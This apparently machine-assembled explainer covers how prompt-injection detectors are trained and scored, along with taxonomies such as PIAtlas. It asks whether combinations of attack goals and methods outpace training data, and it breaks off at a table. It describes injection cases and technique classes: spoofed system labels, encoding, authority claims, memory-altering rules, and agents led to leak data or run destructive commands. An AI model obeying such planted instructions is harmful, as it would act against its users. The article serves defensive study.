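# Can prompt-injection detectors trained on attack examples keep up as attack goals and methods combine?

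## How a detector learns prompt injection from examples

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them although neither its user nor its operator authorised them. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). It would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to hold it off, so fewer clean cases reach the public databases.

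One common defence is a detector, a program that reads incoming text before the language model does and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Many detectors learn to recognise attacks from labelled examples of malicious and harmless text.

### Injection and jailbreaking

These applications are vulnerable because they combine the developer's instructions and the user's document in one input. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a summarising bot. The developer writes a prompt *p* that asks for a short summary of whatever follows, and the user supplies a document *d*, in this case the opening of the American Declaration of Independence. The application joins the two into one string and sends it to the model. If the document also contains a sentence telling the model to skip the summary and print a single word, the model may print that word.

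The injection is direct if the person using the bot typed that sentence, and indirect if a stranger planted it in a web page or email that the bot later reads. The user may never see an indirect injection. Printing a word harms nobody, but a hostile email could make an email assistant send spam without its user's approval. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection as any input that makes a model deviate from its task. This definition excludes text that only misinforms the model, because the task stays the same.

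Jailbreaking is a different attack, which uses a prompt to make a model produce content that its makers trained it to refuse. The summarising bot was not jailbroken, because it did not break a safety rule when it printed the word. A user can also jailbreak a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions without overriding any application's prompt. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to people using it for jailbreaks. As quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

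Not all detector makers separate injections from jailbreaks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a freely available detector, flags both under a single "malicious" label. Protect AI, a security company, built its detector for injection only and warns in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that it does not catch jailbreaks. In *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, the software company deepset gives hate speech as its example of what an injection might produce, which by Willison's criterion sounds more like a jailbreak. Researchers mix the categories too. The test collection in Fomin (2026), *When Benchmarks Lie*, puts injections, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract hidden system information under one malicious label. If a detector catches nearly every jailbreak but misses many injections, a single detection rate on such a mixture can hide the difference.

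### From labelled texts to a filter

deepset's detector is small enough to follow from start to finish. The company first collected 662 prompts and labelled 263 of them as injections and 399 as legitimate requests. Early versions of the detector failed in two ways, and deepset changed the data in response. Switching an injection into another language could get it past the detector, so the company added translations. Joining a legitimate request to an injection could also fool it, so the company added joined examples.

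Li and Liu (2024) used far more text for *InjecGuard*, pooling 20 public datasets into 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections. Some formats that attackers often use, such as CSV files, were rare in the pool, so the researchers had a language model write injections in 17 formats, which added only 435 samples.

Next, a tokenizer cuts each text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a pretrained language model converts the sequence into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects both wording and meaning. deepset used DeBERTa, an open model from Microsoft with 184 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot's model has. Such models can process only short passages at once. Meta's detector takes 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split long documents into segments to scan them.

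Then comes the fitting. A final layer reduces the vector to a score *s* between 0 and 1, and training compares the score with the label *y*, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless text. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

The loss is close to zero when the score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. deepset made three passes over its training prompts. The procedure includes no definition of an attack, so any feature of the text that separates attacks from other prompts will lower the loss, whether it is an attempt to redirect the model or just a word that happens to be more common in one group.

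To turn scores into decisions, the developer sets a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The default is often 0.5. In PromptShield, Jacob and colleagues argue for first deciding what share of harmless traffic is acceptable to block, then finding the threshold that gives that share. They tried several thresholds on the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard. At 0.5, it flagged 22.8% of the attacks in their test and 2.9% of the harmless texts. Reducing false alarms to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which lowered detection to 12.8%.

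Finally, the detector goes in front of the language model. Text that scores below the threshold passes through unchanged, and text that scores above it triggers a refusal. Much of the appeal is that the main model needs no retraining. Either an application developer or the company that hosts the model can install the detector, but the host's job is harder because its traffic includes an enormous number of ordinary chatbot conversations. Users in those conversations have little reason to attack themselves, so almost every flag would be a mistake.

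### Text classifiers and probes

The detectors described so far are text classifiers made by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on labelled attacks. Protect AI used 22 public datasets and added injections crafted from academic papers, security competitions and user feedback. Meta combined public datasets with synthetic injections and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions, and added a term to the loss to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would do harm or succeed. Meta dropped a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally because it found that objective "too broad to be useful".

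*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the renamed successor to InjecGuard. This detector adds a second round of training to reduce over-defence, the flagging of harmless text because it shares words or form with attacks. The developers run every token in the trained classifier's vocabulary through it, one at a time, and note which ones it flags. They then use a language model to write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, and train the classifier again with these texts.

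Most of these classifiers are small, but the strongest PromptShield detector is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

A linear probe instead uses a language model's activations, the internal values that each layer passes on to the next as the model processes text. Fomin ran each text through Llama 3.1 8B, took the activation vector **h** from the final layer at the last token of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression to these vectors. The score is σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and training finds only the weights **w** and the constant *b*. Fitting a probe takes minutes because the language model itself doesn't change. Developers who reach a model only through a company's online interface cannot read its activations, but they can run a smaller open model alongside it and probe that one.

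Both kinds are sample-based detectors, unlike three other tools that do a similar job. The oldest is a set of hand-written rules, usually patterns that match known attack phrases. Rules are fast and precise on vocabulary their writers anticipated (Munirathinam, 2026, *Beyond Pattern Matching*), but they miss paraphrases. Similarity lookup compares the vector of each incoming text with those of stored past attacks. It depends on examples as much as a classifier does, but it does not fit a boundary between malicious and harmless text, and it misses attacks whose meaning is far from everything in the store. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether a text is malicious, with no training on attack examples for that purpose.

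### Reading the scores

The most important measures of a detector are its detection rate and its false-positive rate. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks.

Protect AI's model card shows how they fit together. The company tested its detector on 20,000 prompts from datasets that it had not used in training and published an accuracy of 95.25%, a precision of 91.59% and a recall of 99.74%. It gave no false-positive rate, but only one set of counts fits those figures, up to rounding:

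| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,060 | 30 | 10,090 |
| Harmless texts | 920 | 8,990 | 9,910 |

The detector flags 10,060 of the 10,090 attacks. It also flags 920 of the 9,910 harmless texts, a false-positive rate of about 9%. Its precision is therefore 10,060 out of the 10,980 flagged texts.

Half the prompts in that test were attacks, but attacks are rare in real traffic. Suppose 200 of 20,000 texts were attacks and both rates stayed the same. The detector would probably miss no more than one attack, but it would also flag about 1,840 harmless texts, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Its accuracy would be about 91%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%. Because of this base-rate problem, PromptShield, by Jacob and colleagues, reports detection at false-positive rates of 1% and below.

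Many papers also report the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It is convenient because nobody has to pick a threshold, but it also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Two detectors with similar AUCs can therefore have very different detection rates at a usable threshold. On Meta's private jailbreak benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the second 0.998, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second 97.5%.

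A detector's detection and false-positive rates both depend on the data used to test it. At about 1% false positives, the first Prompt Guard detected 71% of attacks in Meta's original evaluation, 21.2% on that later benchmark and 12.8% on PromptShield. These tests differ in difficulty and in what they count as an attack, so the gap between the results can't be attributed to any single weakness. The security company NeuralTrust sets its own detector's threshold at 1% false positives on validation data, but warns in *prompt-guard-oss-small* that this rate may not hold on other people's traffic.

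### What a random split measures

Developers commonly test a classifier by shuffling the labelled texts, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The classifier cannot have memorised the test texts, but it has been trained on similar ones. If a dataset contains a thousand attacks generated from a handful of templates, a random split puts attacks from every template in both the training and test sets. The score estimates performance on further texts drawn from the same sources in the same proportions, but attackers need not use those sources.

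deepset's result is a good illustration. Its detector classified 115 of 116 test prompts correctly, an accuracy of 99.1%. The company had taken care to keep each prompt and its translation on the same side of the split, which removes the most obvious leak. Yet all the legitimate texts, in training and test alike, were questions or keyword searches, as deepset's *deberta-v3-base-injection* records. A classifier could do well here by learning what a question looks like. An ordinary business email is neither a question nor a search, and the 99.1% is no guide to how the detector would treat one. deepset itself advises users with other kinds of traffic to substitute their own legitimate examples and retrain.

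Pooling many datasets does not fix this and can add another problem. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main comparison, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. One of the harmless datasets is a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier can label these correctly by recognising what an Enron email looks like, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin's probe reached an AUC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset entirely from training and tested on it.

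Protect AI's detector also did worse on unfamiliar data. Its accuracy fell from 99.93% on the company's own evaluation set to 95.25% on the 20,000 prompts from other datasets. Nearly all the new errors were false alarms on harmless text. Recall barely changed, from 99.94% to 99.74%, possibly because the attacks in those datasets resembled those in its training data.

Training and test attacks can have a lot in common even when they are split carefully. For PromptShield, Jacob and colleagues kept whole datasets apart and used different linking phrases in the training and test attacks, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising stock wording. But the same four attack templates appear in both sets. Their best detector caught 94.8% of the test attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, which is evidence that it can handle new documents and new phrasing. It is much weaker evidence that the detector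 can handle an attack method absent from its training examples, which is what an inventive attacker will try to find.

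## Attack goals, attack methods and the number of combinations

Attackers can combine requests and attack templates in many ways. Researchers therefore separate the attack goal, which is what the attacker wants the model to do, from the attack method, which is how the attacker words, disguises or frames the instruction. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address. The attacker could order the assistant to do it, claim to be the user's manager, imitate a notice from the email system, or encode the order so that a casual reader sees only gibberish. The attacker could use the same four methods for another goal, such as deleting the notes.

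*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, defines the terms more exactly. The *request* is the behaviour the attacker wants, and the goal is the category the request falls into, such as data theft. The *payload* is the words that state the request. *Delivery* is how the text reaches the model, for example in an email or on a web page, and the *search method* is how the attacker found the text, by hand or with an automated optimiser. The *construction*, the survey's name for the attack method, is everything that remains. As a test, if someone keeps the request and the delivery fixed and rewrites everything else, whatever changes is the method.

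*On Task, Off Track* (2026) starts from the attacker's goal, which it calls the attack target, and separates it from the injected instruction. The target is the outcome the attacker seeks, including the model's response and any actions and effects, so two instructions with no words in common can share a target.

### Where the distinction is hard to apply

Some methods seem to suit only some goals. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 507 types of attack, most of them from a collection of 932 papers, into a grid of four targets and six techniques. Of the 49 types of indirect injection, 45 aim to take over the system or its tools and the other four aim to disrupt a service. The researchers think this is because instructions planted in outside data are mainly useful against a model that can call tools. By contrast, techniques that directly manipulate the instruction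 appear under all four targets.

Not every method fits every goal, but the five empty squares in the 24-square grid are only weak evidence that those pairings are impossible. One of them is indirect injection used to steal information, yet Iyer and colleagues record two public benchmarks that test this pairing. The square is empty because of how they classified the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis would also object that indirect injection is a way to deliver an attack, not a method.

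A step in an attack can also be both a goal and a method. For example, getting an assistant to save a rule in its long-term memory is a goal, but it is also a method of causing a later action, such as forwarding every invoice. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to classify such steps as one or the other by recording changes to the assistant's memory or settings as a separate property. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which splits an attack into seven components, also records persistence separately.

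In other attacks, the wording reveals the goal. If the attacker only states a request, with no disguise and no reason to comply, nearly every word belongs to the payload. Damianakis and Psounis tried to remove this overlap by replacing the payload in each attack with a placeholder before they studied the method. This did not always work. In the benchmark Agent Security Bench, every attack includes a tool name that matches a single request, so a reader can still work out the request after the payload is gone.

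They also measured how well the method can be identified from the remaining text. They converted 4,663 attack templates into vectors, used an algorithm to sort them into 33 clusters, and compared the clusters with their own labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. An ordinary text encoder scored 0.36. The same encoder scored 0.51 when instructed to represent the text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic. The clusters therefore partly reflected the method, but they also reflected which benchmark a template came from. Two templates built with the same techniques shared a cluster 47.8% of the time if they came from the same benchmark and 0.2% if they did not.

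The hardest instructions to classify are those that may or may not be injections, depending on what the user requested. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. No label based on the sentence alone can be right in both cases.

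To test this problem, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. One email in each pair claims that somebody has already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. They gave both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard the emails alone and counted the email with the claim as the attack. The AUCs were 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

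The result is weaker evidence against the detectors than it seems. The emails contain none of the explicit overrides that Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag. The detectors also never saw the user's request, which determines how the assistant should respond. By the researchers' own standard, it should reply to both versions if the user has asked it to answer such mail and to neither if the user only wanted a summary.

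### PIAtlas: the parts of an injection

Damianakis and Psounis call their framework PIAtlas. They started by fixing the request and asking which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make a model comply, rather than by grouping known attacks. To answer this, they used a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its input. In this account, the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks the instruction against those it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and settles on a form of response. Each step depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class of methods. The six classes divide into 34 techniques, which divide into 131 sub-techniques.

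The two right-hand columns below show how often each class appeared in the 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and in 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant that had working defences.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Typical forms | Techniques | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Plain orders, cancelling earlier orders, adding a step to the user's task | 7 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
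| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitation system labels, invented conversation turns, counterfeit tool results | 5 | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | Encoding, translation, splitting the instruction into pieces | 8 | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims of authority, urgency, emotional appeals | 7 | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Personas, fiction, games | 4 | 13.6% | 4.3% |
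| Output coercion | The form of the response | A required opening, a ban on refusing, a fixed format | 3 | 8.4% | 11.8% |

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because classes are assigned to stretches of text, and a typical attack contains more than one class. For example, an attack that imitates a system label and then claims to come from the user's manager is both structural spoofing and social engineering. Short rules settle close cases. A claim to authority is structural spoofing if it relies on formatting and social engineering if it is made in ordinary prose. Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, but pretending to hold some official position is social engineering.

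The scheme excludes goal, delivery and search method, which leads to some fine distinctions. White text on a white page counts as delivery because the model still receives ordinary words, while invisible characters that reach the model's input count as obfuscation. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* instead divides an attack that hides white text in a résumé into two components, with the résumé as the "carrier" and the white text as the "concealment".

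A language model assigned the labels, and one of the two authors checked 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed closely on classes but gave exactly the same set of techniques to only 56% of the attacks. Nobody outside the project has checked the labels, and the author who checked them helped write the labelling rules. But the difference between the columns is too large for labelling errors to explain. After correction against the human labels, obfuscation still appears in 63% of the competition templates and under 5% of the benchmark ones. A bigger weakness is that all the competition data come from a single contest, and the sample over-represents attempts that got the assistant to send an email.

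### Nine Dimensions: the attack in its setting

Chang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it. They describe every attack by nine properties, each with two categories, and include a property only if changing it affects what a defence must observe, where it can intervene or what it must assume. They applied the scheme to six publicly documented vulnerabilities in real products. The last column below shows how many of the six fall into the right-hand category.

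| Property | Plainer category | More demanding category | Cases of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Source the system distrusts | Source the system trusts | 1 |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text | Several pieces that work together | 1 |
| Visibility | User can see it | Hidden from the user | 1 |
| Interpretability | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translation | 1 |
| Conditionality | Acts at once | Waits for a stated condition | 2 |
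| Agent state | No lasting change | Alters memory or settings | 1 |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Concerns the user's task | 2 |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of its actions or answers | 2 |
| Original task | Disrupts it | Leaves it intact | 3 |

The six cases have little in common. In one, a public issue in a code repository looked like routine work and led a coding agent to publish data from private repositories. In another, an office assistant summarised a document as asked, then stored a malicious rule in its memory after the user answered a question about whether the summary was helpful. A third attack split its instructions between two web pages, neither of which contained the whole plan. In a fourth, a spreadsheet cell made a model print certain characters, and the user's terminal program then sent the data out. Chang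 and colleagues chose the cases for their variety, so the counts in the table don't measure how common each property is in real attacks.

One of the six also appears in PIAtlas, so the two frameworks can be compared. A user asked a computer-use agent to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, which contained a destructive command. Damianakis and Psounis label this instruction manipulation, obfuscation and scenario framing, because the text gave an order, encoded the command and falsely described the machine as a test environment. Chang and colleagues record that the instruction needed decoding, concerned the user's task and left that task intact. The two descriptions overlap only on the encoding. A detector that reads only the PDF could in principle detect everything in the PIAtlas description, but it could not tell whether the command was related to the user's task.

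### What the benchmarks leave untested

Chang and colleagues then labelled nine prompt-injection benchmarks. Most concentrate on one kind of attack, a single visible piece of readable text that takes effect immediately and changes nothing permanently. Hidden, conditional, fragmented and memory-altering attacks appear mainly in benchmarks built to study those properties. A large benchmark is not necessarily a varied one, because it can contain thousands of attacks that differ only in phrasing.

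Nine properties with two categories each give 2⁹ = 512 possible configurations, too many to test exhaustively, so the researchers looked at properties two at a time. There are 36 pairs of properties and four ways to combine the categories in each pair, for a total of 144 combinations. Of these, 19 (13.2%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks, including 15 of the 36 combinations that involve only the more demanding categories.

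If every configuration were feasible, six well-chosen attacks would be enough to cover all 144 pairs, because each attack covers 36 of them. Nine benchmarks still leave some pairs uncovered, which suggests that their designers had similar attacks in mind.

Audits using other categories also found gaps. Damianakis and Psounis found that four benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences for agents each contain two to four of their six classes, and that none contains scenario framing. Iyer and colleagues found that three major benchmarks cover at most six of their 24 squares. Coverage rises to about 80% if each square is weighted by the number of attack types in it, because the benchmarks test what researchers have studied most. Which figure matters depends on whether researchers neglected the other squares because they are unimportant, which the audits cannot show.

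A small experiment by Chang and colleagues gives some reason to think the gaps matter. They took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, none of which succeeded against a recent OpenAI model. A language model then rewrote each attack so that it waited for a condition, concerned the user's own task and changed only the content of the agent's work. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. Placing a small text classifier in front of the model reduced this to three, but the agent completed the user's task in only 40% of runs with the classifier in place. With so few cases, the difference between seven and three could easily be chance. The rise from zero to seven is less likely to be chance, but all three properties changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

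### Counting the combinations

Suppose there are 10 goals and 20 methods, and any method can serve any goal. If each attack uses one method, there are 10 × 20 = 200 combinations.

Attacks often use several methods at once. If an attacker can use one, two or three of the 20, and their order does not matter, the number of possible sets of methods is

C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) = 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

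where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With ten goals this gives 13,500 combinations. Nearly all of the growth comes from the methods. Doubling the number of goals doubles the total, but doubling the number of methods to 40 raises it to 107,000, about eight times as many.

The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as one method. PIAtlas is a convenient illustration because it divides the same attacks at three levels of detail:

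| Level | Methods | Sets of one to three | Combinations with ten goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 6 | 41 | 410 |
| Techniques | 34 | 6,579 | 65,790 |
| Sub-techniques | 131 | 374,791 | 3,747,910 |

The attacks are the same in every row, but the problem can be made to look manageable by counting classes or hopeless by counting sub-techniques. One can even count texts, and Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token sequences at about 10²⁵⁰, most of which are nonsense.

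The multiplication also counts combinations that do not work. Some are impossible. For example, an attacker who forces a one-word answer cannot also get a long document from it. Others are possible but fail in practice. In two public competitions, only 2.2% of 196,196 distinct submissions achieved their objective. This figure measures texts rather than combinations, and some attempts failed because a defence stopped them, but it does show that people can write far more attacks than succeed.

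Duplicates inflate the totals too. When Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets, 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact copies. Iyer and colleagues reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks in the literature to 2,521 distinct groups, and found one well-known attack under 29 names. Combining goals and methods can also make a dataset look more varied than it is. Agent Security Bench contributes 2,000 of the 4,663 templates in PIAtlas's benchmark sample. These were made by putting 400 requests into five wrappers, so they cover many combinations of goal and method but only five ways of building an attack.

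Damianakis and Psounis argue that the methods attackers combine in practice form "a small, enumerable menu rather than an open combinatorial space". They found 631 different sets of techniques in the benchmark templates, while the table above gives a total of 6,579 possible sets even with a limit of three techniques per set. About 77% of the templates use only one or two of the six classes, and none uses more than five.

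This is good evidence about benchmarks but less convincing about attackers. A sample of 4,663 templates could never contain most of the possible sets, especially when 2,000 of them come from five wrappers. In the competition, where people were trying to get past working defences, the proportions were reversed, with about 77% of the templates combining three or more classes. The range of classes may still be limited, but determined attackers combine more of them.

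The simple count is also too low in some respects. It ignores how the attack is delivered, the order in which an attacker applies the methods, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks that use more than three methods. The total of 13,500 is best read as showing how quickly the number of combinations grows. A large number does not necessarily make attacks hard to detect, because a detector does not have to learn each combination separately.

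### Growing catalogues of techniques

The number of named methods is rising. The security company CrowdStrike publishes a catalogue that had over 150 techniques according to its *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, and more than 185 according to an earlier version of its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*. In July 2026 the company added 18 entries and announced a total of over 200 (CrowdStrike, 2026). The current catalogue page puts the total at more than 220. CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to present the threat as large and growing, because it sells a product that detects prompt injection, which it promotes in the July announcement. It also decides when a variation deserves a new name.

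The announcement describes five of the new entries, and PIAtlas already covers four of them: rules that take effect only on a trigger, imitation control markers, instructions split into pieces, and bans on the words a model would use to refuse. In the fifth, a user unknowingly pastes hostile text into a workspace, which Damianakis and Psounis would call delivery.

They made a similar but larger comparison with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They placed 779 in at least one of their six classes and judged that the other 709 described something other than construction, such as a goal or delivery method. None required a seventh class. They did the sorting themselves, and almost anything could fit into classes this broad, so the result does not show that attackers have run out of fundamentally new methods. Iyer and colleagues, who used much finer categories, estimated that about 18%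 of newly reported attacks add something new to their taxonomy.

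## The combinatorial argument, premise by premise

How much the number of combinations matters depends on whether training on some of them helps a detector with the others. Critics of sample-based detectors think it helps very little. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. Combinations multiply. An attacker can pair almost any goal with almost any method, and can use several methods at once.
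2. Training data holds only a small fraction of the combinations.
3. Detectors do poorly on combinations they have not seen.
4. Attackers can move to an uncovered combination cheaply.

If all four premises are true, a developer cannot keep up by adding examples. Suppose the developer collects attacks that steal an email assistant's meeting notes by imitating system notices, and retrains the detector on them. The attacker can then request the notes in an urgent message from a supposed manager, or keep the imitation notice and tell the assistant to delete the notes. Either change takes the attacker a few minutes, while the developer has to collect and label new examples and retrain the detector again.

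### Who makes the argument

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) make nearly the whole argument in *PromptSleuth*. They describe keyword filters and classifiers trained on known injections as "fundamentally reactive", because an attacker can rephrase an instruction, disguise it or chain several together. They want defenders to stop "chasing the endless diversity of attack variants" and look for the attempt to give the model an unauthorised task, which the variants share.

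Other critics make parts of this argument. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *JAILGUARD* that existing detectors do well on attacks made with particular methods but "struggle to detect attacks generated by other methods". They add that running several detectors side by side is a poor remedy because it can produce many false alarms. Jacob and colleagues, in their paper on privilege separation, warn that many defences built by training get worse over time as attackers develop stronger methods. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, accept that vendors can block a technique once somebody discovers it, but they see "an endless array of prompt injection attacks waiting to be discovered".

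These are mostly assertions, and some of the evidence behind them is not about sample-based detectors. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on a new, broader benchmark and found clear weaknesses, but four of the eight are ways of wording the prompt, and none is an ordinary classifier like deepset's or Meta's. Zhang and colleagues were largely describing detectors that rely on keywords, rules or some other narrow measure. Each group was also introducing its own defence.

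In the most dramatic version of the argument, *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff says the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 is a one followed by a million zeroes, and concludes that filters placed around a model do not work. That number is how many different texts of 200,000 tokens can be made from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The number of possible attack texts doesn't show that detectors can't keep up. There are just as many possible emails, yet spam filters are useful, because a classifier scores every text, including those it has never seen. The relevant number is how many attacks differ in ways that affect the score. Damianakis and Psounis offer a much better basis for the argument. They conjecture that attacks built in the same way lie close together, so that paraphrasing leads from one to another, and that small changes rarely turn one construction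 into another. If they are right, a modest number of examples could cover all the paraphrases of a familiar attack and still give no protection against an unfamiliar one.

### Combinations and training data

Simple arithmetic shows that combinations multiply. Ten goals and 20 methods give 200 pairs, or 13,500 combinations if an attack can use up to three methods, although many of these would not work against a real model.

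Training data also plausibly misses most combinations of attack goals and methods, since even very large datasets have such gaps. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairings never occur. For example, "melted" and "apple" are common separately but almost never describe the same picture. Public attack datasets are far smaller, and people assembled them from whatever attacks were available.

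But developers can also use a program to pair every known goal with every known method and have a language model write the texts. Five examples of each of the 13,500 combinations would come to 67,500 texts, fewer than the 76,755 that Li and Liu pooled for InjecGuard. At that level of detail, developers don't have to leave most combinations out of the training data. If methods have to be distinguished as finely as PIAtlas's 131 sub-techniques, though, there are more than three million combinations.

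A detector may miss an unfamiliar pairing of a familiar goal and a familiar method, or it may miss a method that was absent from its training. These failures are easy to confuse, but only the first supports the claim that the growing number of combinations is the problem. A new method would cause the same trouble if there were only one attack goal. It still exposes a real limit on training data, because no program can generate examples of a method that nobody has thought of.

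### Adding goals and methods

The main objection to the argument is that a detector does not have to learn each pairing of goal and method separately. If it learns to recognise goals and methods independently, the number of things it has to learn grows with the number of goals plus the number of methods, rather than with the product of the two.

Imagine a detector that gives each goal *g* a number *a* and each method *m* a number *b*, and adds them:

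score(*g*, *m*) = *a*<sub>*g*</sub> + *b*<sub>*m*</sub>

For 10 goals and 20 methods, a detector that scores each goal and each method separately needs 10 + 20 = 30 terms, while one with a separate score for every pair needs 10 × 20 = 200. Doubling both lists raises the totals to 60 and 800.

The additive detector can work out the score of a pair it has never seen. Suppose data theft scores 3 as a plain order and 5 with a false claim of authority, so the claim adds 2. If deleting files scores 2 as a plain order, it must score 4 with the claim. By repeating this step, one can recover all 200 scores from just 29 pairs, provided the pairs link all the goals and methods together. (It takes 29 and not 30 because adding one to every goal term and subtracting one from every method term changes nothing.)

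Theorists have made the same point more generally. In *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024), the number of training examples needed to show a model every part grows with the sum of the two lists, while the number of unseen combinations can grow with their product. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, extend the idea to any number of properties. If there are *m* properties with *d* possible values each, there are *d*<sup>*m*</sup> combinations. They prove that, when *d* is large enough, about

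2*c*(*md* + *d* log *d*)

randomly chosen combinations are enough for their method to handle all the rest, with a probability above 1 − 1/*c*. For five properties with 20 values each and *c* = 10, this comes to about 3,200 combinations out of 3.2 million.

The theorem requires each property to contribute its own separate term to the log probability of an input, and the training data to include every value of every property. A new method would violate the second condition. The researchers also prove that nobody can do better in general. If the training pairs fall into two groups with no goal or method in common, the data cannot determine the pairings of a goal from one group with a method from the other.

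Ordinary training does not automatically produce this kind of generalisation. Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination of properties at a time from the training data of standard classification benchmarks and measured accuracy on whichever combination the classifier handled worst. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, ordinary training scored 68.0% with every combination present and an average of 7.5% with one missing. Their own method scored 58.7% with one missing, but it needs a label for every property of every training example. Detector datasets usually label each example only as malicious or harmless, so a developer would have to add labels for goal and attack method before using it.

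Uselis and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice in image models. They proved that seeing each value of a property in two combinations is enough for a model to handle unseen combinations, if it represents an image as a sum of its properties. They also trained models to name two properties of an image, such as the colour and identity of a digit, each with three possible values. With two combinations per value in training, the models were almost perfect on familiar combinations but often much worse on unseen ones. Accuracy fell by about 78% for naming digits, but by as little as 3% for some other properties.

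More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. In a version with one combination per value, quadrupling the data still left accuracy 60–80% lower on unseen combinations. This is unsurprising, because each colour appeared with only one digit, so the data gave no way to tell the two apart. But when the training data included over three-quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

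Three-quarters of all combinations still grows with the product, so this is far from the efficiency claimed in the objection. However, most of these models were trained from scratch, while detectors start from pretrained language models. Pretrained image models did better in the same study, but still far from perfectly. The results show that a model can fail to learn goals and methods separately even when its training data would allow it, but not how often text detectors fail this way.

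### When the method hides the goal

Even a detector that learns goals and methods separately must be able to recognise the goal when the attacker uses the method. A false claim of authority before an order to send the notes leaves the order readable. But if the attacker encodes the order, a small classifier may be unable to decipher it, and then it can't use what it has learned about the goal.

The problem appears with just two kinds of instruction and two ways of writing them. Suppose the training data has no harmless instructions in encoded form:

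| | Plain text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful instruction** | Labelled malicious | Labelled malicious |
| **Harmless instruction** | Labelled harmless | No examples |

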